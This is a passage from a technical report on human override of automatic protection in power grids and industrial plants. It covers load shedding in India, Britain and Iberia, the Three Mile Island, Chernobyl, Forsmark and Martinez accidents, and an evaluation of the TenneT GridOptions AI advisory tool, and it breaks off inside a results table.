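| 5.8 s | 48.8 Hz | The first stage disconnects 600 MW of customers | 400 MW short |
| 8.2 s | 48.6 Hz | The second stage disconnects another 600 MW | 200 MW over |
| 42 s | 50.0 Hz | The frequency is back to normal and still rising | Generators must cut output by 200 MW |

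Some schemes also use relays that respond to how fast the frequency is falling. After a very large loss, these can act before the frequency is dangerously low.

Reconnection is slower and depends on people. A control room has to find enough spare generation and then reconnect customers in steps. After the Indian blackout of 31 July 2012, Delhi started two 30 MW gas turbines and used them to supply several feeders, including two for the metro. Within minutes the load fluctuated widely, the frequency fell to 47.4 Hz and the turbines tripped. India's Enquiry Committee (2012) thought that the metro might have connected too much load at once. In a small system, even a modest extra load makes the frequency fall quickly. If the turbines had a combined rating of 75 MVA and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the formula gives a fall of 0.83 Hz per second for an extra 10 MW, four times as fast as for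 the loss of a power station in the example above.

Operators can choose the stages and settings beforehand and manage the aftermath, but automatic load shedding happens too fast for them to approve each disconnection. Of the three arrangements people call "human in the loop", only review afterwards is possible.

### India, July 2012: orders to shed load by hand

Two blackouts on successive days cut off about 36,000 MW of demand in northern India and then about 48,000 MW across the north, east and north-east. Before each blackout, control room operators tried to shed load manually and largely failed.

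The northern states were importing heavily because the monsoon had failed and demand was high. Just before the first collapse, four of them were together drawing 1,865 MW more than scheduled, according to figures in the preliminary *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012* (2012). With many lines out of service, one circuit between Bina and Gwalior had become the main link from the west. It was carrying about 1,450 MW, roughly twice the load at which its voltage begins to sag but well below the load at which it would overheat.

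Under-frequency relays could not help at this stage. The frequency was 49.68 Hz, inside the permitted range, because the grid as a whole had enough power and only the route was overloaded. Regional dispatchers therefore had to instruct the state control centres to disconnect customers. The Enquiry Committee, citing written messages and recorded telephone calls, describes their efforts as "desperate". The states' log books record load shedding, yet the flow on the line hardly changed. The committee does not explain the discrepancy. The logs could still be accurate if, for example, demand rose elsewhere in the same state by the same amount.

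At 02:33 on 30 July the line's protection relay disconnected it, although there was no fault. The relay divides voltage by current to estimate how far away a short circuit is. The lower the result, the closer the fault. At 400 kV and a comfortable load of 691 MW, the result is about 232 ohms. At 374 kV and 1,450 MW, it is about 96 ohms, apparently low enough for the relay to treat the load as a distant fault. The preliminary report says such a trip "would be a surprise in real-time operation", and the committee found that operators could not readily tell whether a given load would set off a relay. Less than four seconds after the line disconnected, the last alternating-current links to the north had opened and the region had lost about 5,800 MW of imports.

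The same line tripped for the same reason the next day, again after instructions to shed load had achieved little. On 6 August the states resolved that their control centres would carry out instructions from the national and northern control centres immediately, "without waiting for further instructions from any other authority". The grid companies also introduced an automatic scheme that sheds load in the north if the supply through Gwalior fails. Such a scheme had been approved before the blackouts, but nobody had put it into service.

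### Why the Indian relays gave so little relief

Once the north was cut off, relays should have shed load automatically. Event recorders logged the separation at about 02:33:15 and a frequency of 47.7 Hz at 02:33:22. The clocks were not all consistent, but those times imply that frequency fell by about 0.3 Hz per second on average. The region had agreed to shed about 4,000 MW through under-frequency relays and another 6,000 MW through relays that respond to the rate of fall. The committee found that these relays provided "practically" no relief.

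According to the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission's *Record of Proceedings* (2013) for January, the grid operator later told the commission that only 16% of the agreed 10,000 MW disconnected on the first day and 13% on the second. The first day's total was about 1,600 MW, against a shortage of 5,800 MW.

The Enquiry Committee believed that the grid could have been saved if the relays had worked. The Ministry of Power's *Faults in Power Grids* (2012), a statement to parliament, is more cautious. It says working relays, a proper response from generators and compliance with dispatchers' instructions "would have further assured" safe operation. This caution seems justified because, although the agreed blocks of load were large enough to cover the shortage, many lines also tripped on high voltage during the collapse, and disconnecting thousands of megawatts of customers tends to raise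 the voltage.

The committee's report does not explain why the relays failed to act. Evidence given to the regulator over the following months suggests three problems, although most of it describes the condition inspectors found the relays in after the blackouts.

In February 2013 the secretary of the northern region's power committee told the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission that 90 of the 148 relays in Uttar Pradesh were defective. Punjab reported only eight defective relays but had no spares to replace them. Inspectors also found relays out of order at a substation in Himachal Pradesh and at two others that served Haryana's feeders.

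Other relays worked but were set to act at too low a frequency. The regional committee recommended that the three stages act at 48.8, 48.6 and 48.2 Hz. Delhi had set its relays to 48.0, 47.9 and 47.7 Hz, and said these settings were for a separate scheme to keep parts of the city running as an island. On 31 July the frequency in the collapsing area paused at about 48.12 Hz for around a minute, which was low enough to trigger all three recommended stages but none of Delhi's. Delhi's representative claimed 1,000 to 1,200 MW of relief during the disturbances, whereas the grid operator counted 176 MW of an expected 600 MW from Delhi's under-frequency relays on the first day.

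In Chandigarh, an inspector found a relay set to wait ten seconds when it should have acted instantly. If it had the same setting in July, the frequency on the first day would have fallen from nearly normal to 47.7 Hz before the delay ran out.

The third problem was that a relay can work correctly but disconnect a feeder that already has no power. The Northern Region was 3,548 MW short of demand at its July peak, and Indian utilities often managed such shortages by cutting off feeders in turn. If a feeder on that rota also belongs to the automatic scheme, cutting it off manually removes load that the relay was meant to shed. Haryana gave this explanation to the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission in 2011, when its relays were working but had shed too little load.

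The best measurements of this overlap come from southern India, where the grid did not collapse. From September 2012 the grid operator there checked how much load was actually available on the feeders in the scheme, and found only 30% to 50% of what the utilities had declared. It told the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission that the utilities had confirmed the figure and attributed the gap to manual shedding on the same feeders. Some utilities had also declared the highest load a feeder had ever carried, which overstates the relief available on an ordinary day. These records do not show how much of the northern shortfall in July 2012 came from overlap.

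The regulator's Grid Code already required utilities to divide feeders into four groups with no overlap, according to the northern grid operator's summary in Central Electricity Regulatory Commission's *ROP in Petition Nos. 221/MP/2012 & 263/MP/2012* (2013). The groups were for scheduled cuts, unscheduled manual cuts, under-frequency relays, and special protection schemes. The regulator ordered the northern utilities to keep all their relays in working order and repair defective ones quickly. It also told Delhi that load set aside for its islands had to be additional to its share of the regional scheme.

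Enforcement was difficult. The regional committee was responsible for monitoring the relays, but its secretary said the committee had not thought it proper to file a petition against its own members. In March 2014, after the regulator's order of December 2013, the frequency in the north fell rapidly for about half a second. The grid operator thought the fall was fast enough that some rate-of-fall relays should have acted, and told the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission that none had.

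Not all of this should be called disuse by operators. A utility's maintenance staff may leave a relay broken without anyone in a control room deciding to do without it, and these records don't show that operators switched relays off because they distrusted them. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously is hard to follow here, because a relay may go years without having to act and a broken one causes no trouble on an ordinary day. Somebody therefore has to test the relays to find the broken ones.

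### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

British relays acted much more as engineers intended. At 16:52 lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's protection cleared the fault correctly, but the Hornsea offshore wind farm and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas-fired power station dropped off the grid, as did many small local generators. The combined loss was larger than the system operator's reserves could cover.

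The reserves still stopped the fall at about 49.1 Hz, and the frequency began to recover. About a minute after the lightning strike, a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped too. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and the first stage of automatic shedding disconnected about 1.1 million customers, roughly 5% of demand.

An operator would not have had time to approve the load shedding, even though the whole sequence took more than a minute. For most of that minute the frequency was steady or rising, and an operator asked to cut off a million customers would have had good reason to refuse. There was good reason to agree only once the last turbine tripped, a few seconds before the relays acted.

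People made the decisions that followed. Staff at Little Barford shut down the remaining gas turbine by hand because steam pressure was building up. This protected the station but further reduced supply to a grid that was already short of power. The national control room called on other generators and brought the frequency back to 50 Hz within about five minutes. Distribution companies waited for the control room's instruction before reconnecting customers, all of whom had power again within about 45 minutes.

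The worst disruption came from automation that the control room did not supervise. Some modern commuter trains around London shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, although the railway's power supply had not failed. Drivers restarted some of them, but others had to wait for a technician, and passengers were stuck for hours. The shutdown surprised the drivers, who had no way to override it. The grid operators could hardly have allowed for it, since another industry was responsible for the trains' protection settings.

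### Iberia, 28 April 2025

Automatic load shedding also acted in Spain and Portugal in 2025 but could not stop a complete blackout. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports losses of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, and a cascade lasting about 90 seconds.

*28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarizes the final report by a panel of 49 European experts. The report attributes the collapse to several interacting causes: oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in generators' output, and generators that disconnected. Voltage rose quickly, more generators disconnected, and the grid collapsed. It was the first blackout of this kind in Europe.

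S&P Global's *Spain blackout probe to focus on reasons for overvoltage* (2025) reported that one of the investigators' main questions from the start was why the defence plans had not stopped the collapse. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), maintains that its defence systems activated as planned but that such systems cannot contain an incident of this kind. Red Eléctrica has an interest in that conclusion, but the physics supports it. Under-frequency relays disconnect customers to correct a shortage of power. In Iberia, the shortage arose because high voltage was disconnecting generators. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage further. The relays could therefore respond correctly to the frequency and still worsen the high voltage that was driving the collapse.

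Operators had intervened by hand in the half hour before, when power and frequency swung back and forth across the European grid. Under a procedure agreed with its French counterpart, Red Eléctrica switched a direct-current link between the two countries to "fixed power", a mode in which the link carries a constant flow and no longer adjusts to grid conditions. The operators in effect restricted the automation, but openly and under a written rule, unlike the refinery operators who gradually narrowed the limits on Boder's optimiser. Red Eléctrica says the measure has damped oscillations very effectively over the years and did not reduce the European support Spain received on the day.

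Operators also cut exports to France and reconnected lines in southern Spain. These steps calmed the oscillations too, but they raised the voltage, which stayed within its operating range at that point. It would be unfair to call them mistakes, because the operators used an established method to deal with the immediate problem. The voltage became uncontrollable only later, within a minute or two, when there was no time left for manual correction.

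Restoration took much longer than in Britain because operators had to rebuild the grid from nothing. Power stations that can start without outside supply formed small islands, which control rooms then joined together. Power Peak Digest reports eight such islands in Spain by 15:30, three hours after the collapse, as well as failed first attempts and lines that tripped repeatedly. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00.

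The expert panel recommends stronger operating practices, better grid monitoring, and closer coordination and data sharing between the companies involved. Spain began making changes before the panel finished. Red Eléctrica kept more conventional power stations running to steady the voltage, and in June 2025 the regulator approved rules that give wind and solar plants a larger role in controlling it. These measures sensibly target voltage, since more load shedding would not have helped.

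### Low voltage: relays or operators

Voltage can also collapse, and then disconnecting customers does help. Under-voltage load shedding does this automatically and is common in the United States. European grid operators usually leave the decision to control room staff.

A simplified calculation shows how the need arises. If customers at the end of a line draw no reactive power and nothing supports the voltage there, the most power the line can deliver is

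maximum power = V² / (2X)

where V is the voltage at the sending end and X the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Two parallel 400 kV lines of 40 ohms each have a joint reactance of 20 ohms and can deliver 4,000 MW. If one trips, the limit drops to 2,000 MW. A city that needs 2,200 MW then has to lose at least 200 MW of demand, even if the country has plenty of generation and the frequency is exactly 50 Hz.

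The time operators have to act depends on the customers' equipment. Heaters draw less power at low voltage, so demand might drop to 1,900 MW at first. Local transformers then raise the customers' voltage step by step, and demand recovers. If demand rises by 10 MW every ten seconds, the line reaches its limit after 100 seconds, and an alert operator with a prepared list of feeders could act in time. But on a hot day much of the load may be air conditioners, whose motors can stall within seconds of a voltage dip and then draw far more current, so manual shedding would come too late.

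The main argument for leaving the decision to operators is that a voltage drop is ambiguous, because voltage also dips briefly during an ordinary short circuit, which protection equipment clears in a fraction of a second. An automatic scheme needs a delay to ignore such dips, and if the delay is badly chosen, the scheme either cuts off customers unnecessarily or acts too late. An operator can look at the whole grid and try other measures first, such as switching in capacitors or starting a nearby generator.

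A rough comparison of lost energy still favours automation where a collapse would be large. If a needless operation cuts off 200 MW for half an hour, customers lose 100 MWh. If a collapse cuts off 10,000 MW for ten hours, they lose 100,000 MWh. Counting energy alone, the scheme reduces total losses if it prevents more than one collapse that operators would have missed for every 1,000 times it acts needlessly. The case for automation is weaker where operators have minutes to respond and would miss very few collapses.

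The manual approach did not work in India on either day. Dispatchers knew which line was in danger and what would relieve it, and they had far more than 100 seconds to act, but the remedy depended on a chain of instructions through control centres that did not deliver it. A simple under-voltage relay at Bina might not have done better. The voltage there was 374 kV before the first trip and 362 kV before the second, so a relay set at 90% of 400 kV (360 kV) would not have operated either time. The scheme that India adopted afterwards avoids this problem because it acts on the loss of supply through Gwalior, without waiting for the voltage or frequency to fall.

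### When a shedding stage adds to the shortage

Rooftop panels and small solar farms can make an otherwise sound load-shedding scheme harmful. They connect to the same feeders as customers, so a relay that disconnects a feeder removes their output along with the customers' load. The table shows a hypothetical load-shedding stage with four feeders at noon.

| Feeder | Customers' demand | Local solar output | Relief from disconnecting it |
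|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 MW | 5 MW | 25 MW |
| B | 25 MW | 20 MW | 5 MW |
| C | 20 MW | 35 MW | −15 MW |
| D | 25 MW | 45 MW | −20 MW |
| Whole stage | 100 MW | 105 MW | −5 MW |

A load-shedding stage that disconnects 100 MW of demand along with 105 MW of local generation leaves the grid 5 MW shorter of power than before. The frequency then falls faster towards the threshold for the next stage, which may have the same defect. A milder version of this happened in Britain in 2019, when load shedding also disconnected local generators and so relieved the national grid by much less than the amount of demand it cut off.

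An operator who knows this has good reason to question the scheme on a sunny day, but disabling the stage would be a poor response because the same four feeders would provide 100 MW of relief after sunset. A relay that also measures the direction of power flow could skip any feeder that is exporting. In the example, it would disconnect only A and B, providing 30 MW of relief and leaving far fewer people without power. Engineers can also choose feeders by season and time of day, if someone keeps the list up to date. The southern Indian utilities that declared each feeder's highest load made a related mistake, because they also counted on relief that depended on the time of day.

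### Actions on record, trust seldom

Grid investigations establish the order of events better than almost any other evidence on automation. The Indian committee compared disturbance recorders, event loggers, frequency measurements from several regions, messages and telephone recordings. These sources can show that a relay stayed closed at 48.12 Hz or that a dispatcher asked for load shedding, but seldom whether anyone trusted the scheme. A state operator who did not act on an instruction may have doubted it, lacked the authority, or tried and found the feeders already off, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

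Investigators also tend to stop once customers have power again and the causes are clear. To learn whether an unexpected operation changes how much people rely on a load-shedding scheme, they would have to return a year later and check which relays were still in service, and at what settings.

In January 2013 India's Central Electricity Regulatory Commission told the northern utilities to record, on a form it had designed, each relay's setting, whether its feeder was also on the rota for manual cuts, when the relay was last checked and who checked it. A second form compares the approved load relief with the actual relief each time a relay operates. If utilities filled in both forms for several years, a researcher could see which relays they kept, reset or let lapse after an operation, and could ask the named officer why.

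## Plant accidents: protection overridden wrongly and rightly

Grid records seldom show why an operator stepped in or held back, but after a serious plant accident, investigators can ask the crew. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) took more than 150 formal depositions and heard evidence from the four men who had dealt with the first minutes of that nuclear accident. Such evidence lets us compare crews who caused harm by overriding protection with crews who prevented harm by stepping in.

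### Three Mile Island, 1979

The Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, about half full of water with steam above it, maintained that pressure. The crew used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole cooling system held, a method that works only while the rest of the system is free of steam. If water boils in the reactor, the steam pushes water into the pressurizer, and the level there rises even though the reactor is running short of water.

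At 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. Within eight seconds, automation correctly shut down the turbine, opened a relief valve on the pressurizer as the pressure rose, and shut down the reactor. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A panel light showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, so the crew assumed the valve had closed.

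| Time since the pumps stopped | In the plant | On the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve stuck open | A light suggesting that it had closed |
| 48 seconds | A pump that the crew had started was adding water faster than the leak removed it | Pressure falling, level rising |
| 1 minute 45 seconds | The steam generators boiled dry, so the reactor's water warmed and expanded | Level rising further |
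| 2 minutes | Emergency injection started automatically, at about 1,000 gallons a minute | Pressure dropping sharply, level still rising |
| Between 4 and 5 minutes | An operator stopped one injection pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute | Level still rising, temperature steady |
| Between 5 and 6 minutes | Water began to boil in the reactor and pushed more water into the pressurizer | Level higher still |

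The operators had been trained to keep the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because without a cushion of steam, pressure is hard to control and equipment may be damaged. Edward Frederick, who cut the flow, told the commission he had believed that "we were soon going to have a solid system". If nothing had been leaking, as he assumed, he would have been right to hurry. The pressurizer normally held about 700 cubic feet of steam, and full injection of 1,000 gallons (about 134 cubic feet) a minute would have filled that space in little more than five minutes.

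But the system lost about 32,000 gallons of water in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. Some escaped through the stuck valve and some through a line that the crew had opened to drain what they took for surplus water. Full injection would have supplied three times the average loss, but the reduced flow supplied less than a third of it. Much of the core was uncovered and severely damaged, though very little radiation reached the public. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had left the injection alone.

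They had plenty of time to reverse the decision, since the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. But no display showed directly that the water had reached boiling point, and more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. David Strobhar, who worked on the plant's alarms after the accident, recalls in Chemical Processing that some were behind the main panel, where operators could not see them. The crew also had to deal with a second fault, two closed valves that kept emergency water from the steam generators for eight minutes. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. The commission thought this fault made no significant difference to the outcome, but it distracted the crew from the leak.

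The commission called the operators' actions the main reason a minor fault became a serious accident. It traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, and held the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator responsible for these failings.

### Chernobyl, 1986

Frederick acted on a reading that surprised him, but at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, managers had decided months in advance to block some of the reactor's protection. They wanted to measure how much electricity a turbine could generate as it coasted to a stop, and to keep the reactor running so that they could repeat the test. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, the managers sent the plan, including the bypasses, to the government regulator in January 1986 and treated the lack of a reply as approval.

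People who plan a bypass have time to analyse it and consult an independent expert, but an operator responding to a rising level does not. Better displays might have helped at Three Mile Island, but a planned bypass mainly needs a competent person to review it beforehand. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, examined each protection the crew had reportedly disabled.

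| Protection | Did the rules allow it? | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval, but the crew left it blocked during about 11 hours of unplanned running at half power | None |
| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stop | Yes, and normal procedures required operators to block it at low power | It might only have brought the destruction forward |
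| Automatic shutdown on low water in the steam drums | The crew broke a rule by not resetting the trip level, but protection at a lower level stayed active | None |

Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, estimates that blocking the turbine trip delayed the accident by 39 seconds. IChemE states that most of the emergency shutdown systems were out of action, which goes further than the IAEA's findings.

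As the crew reduced power for the test on 26 April, it fell unexpectedly to 30 MW of heat. They could not raise it to the planned 700 MW, so they improvised and made the most dangerous decision, which was to go ahead at 200 MW with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. In that state, more steam in the core increased the power, which produced more steam. The rods also had graphite sections that displaced water as they moved in, so an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power at the bottom of the core. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The IAEA's advisers could not establish what started the final surge, but they thought that inserting the rods was probably a decisive factor.

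The crew could see little of this danger. It depended on how many rods were effectively in the core, a figure that took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate on a computer about 50 metres from the control desk. Operators believed the minimum number of rods was meant to keep the power evenly distributed, and did not know that it also affected how strongly the reactor responded to steam. Engineers had discovered the flaw in the rods in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them.

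In 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators almost entirely, and the IAEA's advisers accepted their account without working out alternatives. As Nuclear Engineering International summarises that view, only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned the design's drawbacks into a disaster. The 1992 report shifted much of the blame to the design and the Soviet safety system, but it still called the crew's critical actions "most ill judged", especially the decision to change the test on the spot. Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, rejected even this version, though as the plant's former deputy chief engineer he had a personal stake in the argument. Three of the bypasses that the 1986 account treated as harmful probably made no difference to the outcome.

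### Forsmark, 2006

On 25 July 2006, a mistake during switchyard work caused a short circuit outside Forsmark 1, a Swedish reactor running at full power. The resulting voltage surge reached the plant's emergency power system, which had four parallel sections, any two of which were enough. According to KSU, the Swedish nuclear industry's training company, circuits designed to protect components shut down the battery-backed supply in two sections. The diesel generators in those sections could not connect without that supply, so the reactor lost part of its emergency protection.

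The reactor shut down automatically, and the other two sections kept it cool. But the crew lost some of their screens and the position indicators for half the control rods. An official event report, reproduced by the Dutch nuclear power archive the Laka Foundation, confirms that staff had difficulty supervising the plant. To find out whether the reactor had shut down, they checked the neutron detectors in the core, which did not depend on the missing indicators. At Three Mile Island, a hot drain pipe also gave the crew an independent sign that their relief valve was open, but they dismissed it.

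Over the next 20 minutes, the Forsmark crew worked through written checks they had practised in a simulator and found that two cooling circuits were supplying enough water. They then held a short meeting and, 22 minutes after the short circuit, restored power to the two dead sections by hand. KSU wrote that they connected the diesels, but the two Swedish regulators, SKI and SSI, reported in *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007) that they reconnected power from outside the plant. The water stayed at least 1.9 metres above the core.

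*Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) treats Forsmark as a rescue. KSU maintains that automation was enough to keep the reactor safe that day. Reactor owners control KSU and would benefit from that conclusion, but the regulators also found that cooling was sufficient throughout. The crew had restored a safety margin. If none of the diesels had connected and the regional grid had also failed, the crew would have needed to find power within 40 to 60 minutes. If all four sections had lost power and nobody had acted for eight hours, the core would very probably have melted.

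Lackman and Söderlund's other case is a clearer example of operators rescuing a plant. In October 1989 a turbine failed at Vandellós 1 in Spain and started a fire, which melted the pipes that supplied compressed air to most of the valves. Each valve also had a handwheel, so the crew adjusted valves by hand. They concentrated on keeping the two remaining circulation fans running and restored the heat-removal system the next day. The temperature had come within 5 °C of the point at which the reactor could have lost all cooling.

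According to Lackman and Söderlund, the nuclear industry tended to add automation after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and give operators fewer ways to stop protection. Forsmark and Vandellós are good arguments for letting operators start, reconnect and work equipment by hand, but neither crew had to stop a reactor protection function that was working. A rule against cutting back emergency cooling would have saved the core at Three Mile Island without hindering the crew at Forsmark. The rule also carries a risk, because forced injection would have filled the pressurizer within minutes if Frederick had been right that nothing was leaking. A protective device can also cause the trouble itself, as happened with Forsmark's battery supplies, so somebody needs the authority to reverse what it has done.

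The 30-minute rule at Swedish nuclear plants reduces the pressure on operators to intervene by requiring that anything the plant needs within half an hour of an incident happen automatically. Operators may still act sooner, and after Forsmark the Swedish nuclear inspectorate made it easier for them to do so. According to the electricity exchange Nord Pool (2006), the inspectorate's conditions for restarting the reactors included control-room displays that keep working when power fails and a gas turbine that operators can run from the control room.

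### Martinez, 2023

Protection can also stop working without anyone deciding to bypass it. On 19 November 2023, a furnace tube ruptured during the start-up of a processing unit at Marathon's renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report* (2025) puts the damage at about $350 million. The CSB reports that one employee suffered third-degree burns over 80% of his body and spent more than six months in critical condition.

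The furnace had interlocks to shut it down if the flow of diesel fell too low or the temperature downstream rose too high. A manual valve that should have been closed was open, which let diesel bypass the furnace. The flowmeter was upstream of this valve and still showed flow. Any diverted diesel would have rejoined the pipe before the temperature sensors, so it could have kept their readings down. According to the CSB, neither interlock activated.

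The CSB attributes the Martinez fire to the misaligned valve and poor combustion, so the accident does not support the common belief that false trips drive operators to bypass interlocks. Deepwater Horizon comes closer to supporting it, because the crew bypassed a shutdown to avoid interruptions. At Martinez, operators needed to step in because the automation had not. EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB Finds Six Safety Issues in Marathon Martinez Fire* (2025) reports that the plant lacked effective alarms for its safe operating limits. The CSB now recommends clear criteria for when staff should stop troubleshooting near a furnace and shut it down remotely, according to JOIFF's *CSB Calls for Stronger Fired Heater Safety After Major Fire*.

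In a milder case at Forsmark 2 in 2006, a neutron detector short-circuited and read 500% as the reactor restarted after refuelling. SKI and SSI report that this raised the average reading so much that the monitoring system switched from its low-power range to its full-power range, so the low-power protection could no longer act. A register of approved bypasses would have shown nothing unusual at either plant.

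### The cases in the four-outcome table

The table of misuse, disuse and appropriate responses works better for single decisions than for whole accidents, because a crew can make several kinds of decision within minutes.

| Decision | Was the automation right? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island: cut back emergency injection | Yes | Disuse |
| Three Mile Island: assume that the relief valve had closed | No | Misuse |
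| Chernobyl: block the turbine trip | It would probably not have saved the reactor | No clear place |
| Chernobyl: rely on the emergency rods | No, they probably added power at first | Misuse |
| Forsmark: leave the shutdown and two working power sections alone | Yes | Appropriate reliance |
| Forsmark: restore the other two sections by hand | No | Appropriate intervention |
| Martinez: let the furnace run while the interlocks were inactive | No | Misuse |

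The crew at Three Mile Island distrusted automation that was working and believed that a failed valve was closed. Each mistake reinforced the other, because with the valve closed, the rising water level had to mean there was too much water. Advice to trust automation more, or to trust it less, would have corrected only one of these errors.

"Misuse" is also a harsh word for what happened at Chernobyl and Martinez. The Chernobyl crew did not know about the flaw in the rods, and the flow reading at Martinez looked normal.

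### Overrides that leave no report

Investigators start with accidents, so they mostly see the overrides that ended badly. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that operators override protection 1,000 times. Five of those overrides cause an accident, 45 prevent one and 950 make no difference. If every accident leads to a report, but only one in 15 prevented accidents does, there will be five reports of overrides that caused accidents and three of overrides that prevented them. A reader of those reports would conclude that most overrides are harmful, although operators prevented nine accidents for every one they caused.

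Harmless bypasses are also missing from the reports. Operators at Bayer's pesticide plant in West Virginia had bypassed the interlock before without causing an explosion, but those bypasses became relevant to investigators only because a later one ended in disaster. Estimating how dangerous a bypass is would require counting the uneventful ones too.

Lackman and Söderlund suspect that operators matter more to safety than accident reports suggest. They found it very difficult to document cases of someone stopping an incident early, though experienced staff told them many such stories. The stories fit their hypothesis, but people also remember their successes better than overrides that achieved nothing. Before Three Mile Island, regulators assumed that operators made plants safer. Roger Mattson of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the President's Commission about a mindset in which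 "the operator was a force for good". The opposite assumption later shaped design, but neither was based on a count of how often interventions helped.

A plant's own reports can have a different bias. Bullemer and Reising describe a study of incident reports from 1992 and 1993 at five plants. On average, the reports attributed 42% of incidents to people and their working conditions, whereas an industry report from the same period had put the human contribution as high as 80% to 85%. The researchers found that staff were reluctant to name people as a cause. Most abnormal situations were never reported. They occurred almost daily in large plants, and staff usually handled them well, for example by switching a poorly performing controller to manual.

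### Judging a decision after the result

The shift supervisor at Three Mile Island had an explanation for the hot drain pipe on the stuck valve that was reasonable at first. The fault seems obvious because 200 °F meant an open valve under one emergency procedure, and the pipe reached 285 °F. But a slight leak had kept the pipe near 200 °F on ordinary days, and the supervisor remembered a reading of about 230 °F that morning. He also knew that the valve had opened briefly, so he expected the pipe to stay hot for a while. This explanation became weaker as the minutes passed.

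The best evidence that the mistake was more than one crew's carelessness is that other operators had already made a similar one. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues about an event in which operators wrongly turned off emergency cooling. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it did not. If different operators misread similar signs in the same way, replacing the operators is unlikely to solve the problem.

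A good outcome can also make a crew's decision look better than it was. At Forsmark, the crew reconnected two power sections after an unexplained electrical fault, and it turned out well. Had the fault still been present, reconnecting them might have damaged the equipment, and investigators might have asked why the crew had not left two adequate cooling circuits alone. A fairer test would give other licensed crews only the readings available at the time, in a simulator, and compare their choices. The crews would have to be unfamiliar with the accident, so most nuclear operators could not be tested on Three Mile Island.

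### Looking for the near misses

Databases that also cover minor events reduce the selection problem. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run one for nuclear incidents worldwide, and US plants file event reports with their regulator. Such reports can include successful interventions. The Laka Foundation reproduces a report from May 2013, when a reactor lost two of the three phases of its electricity supply. The fuel had no cooling for a time, and the control-room indications were ambiguous. Operators restored power by hand more than 30 hours before the water in the fuel pool would have boiled.

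SKI and SSI's annual report briefly describes another case. During a turbine test at Forsmark 1 in October 2006, wrongly set relays prevented the crew from resetting a partial shutdown. While they were trying to fix this, control rods began to move into the core, and the operators shut down the reactor manually. Nobody was hurt and nothing broke, so the event would never have appeared in a collection of accidents.

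Even these records include few events. According to KSU, Swedish nuclear plants reported 35 events at level 1 or 2 of the international severity scale between 1991 and early 2007, or about two a year. Lackman and Söderlund therefore recommend observing operators during ordinary work, as Balfe's team did with rail signallers. Observers would see small corrections that no one reports, but they might wait years to see anyone override a protection system.

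Control-system logs could fill part of that gap. Researchers could collect every case over several years in which an operator manually blocked, reset or reversed a protection system, regardless of the outcome, and rerun it in a plant simulator without the operator's action. The rerun would show whether the intervention had prevented harm, caused it or made no difference, provided the simulator reproduced the fault correctly. Six years after the Chernobyl accident, experts still disagreed about that.

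## AI in working control rooms and the rules on human override

The crews at Three Mile Island and Forsmark supervised conventional automation. AI has since entered a few working control rooms, mainly as an adviser that recommends actions for the operator to carry out. An operator can reject the advice by ignoring it, but an AI controller moves valves, fans or breakers itself, so an operator who disagrees has to override it, limit its output or switch it off.

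### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Its senior operators use GridOptions, one of the first AI advisory tools in a transmission company's control room. The tool looks for overloads forecast for the next 24 hours and proposes ways to prevent them by switching substation equipment to reroute power.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators work with GridOptions. The operator chooses a forecast and sees the hours in which lines would be overloaded under the default strategy. The operator then opens a table of alternative strategies, checks which lines each would leave overloaded, and looks up the switching actions on a drawing of the substation. GridOptions cannot carry out any of these actions, so the operator directs the switching by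 telephone.

The tool offers five strategies, with evidence for and against each. Its designers hoped this would reduce the over-reliance and under-reliance that can arise when an operator can only accept or reject a single recommendation. Operators have to compare the strategies, so they can't accept the advice without looking at it. But all five depend on the same forecast and the same model of the grid, so an error in either could make all five unsound, and comparing them would not reveal it.

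The tool's only users, eight senior operators, each took part in the evaluation individually in the control room, but only three did the second half.

| Measure | Operators | Score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 11 set sub-tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload | 3 | 0.0 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 3 | 100 |
| Similarity between operators | 3 | 99.3 |

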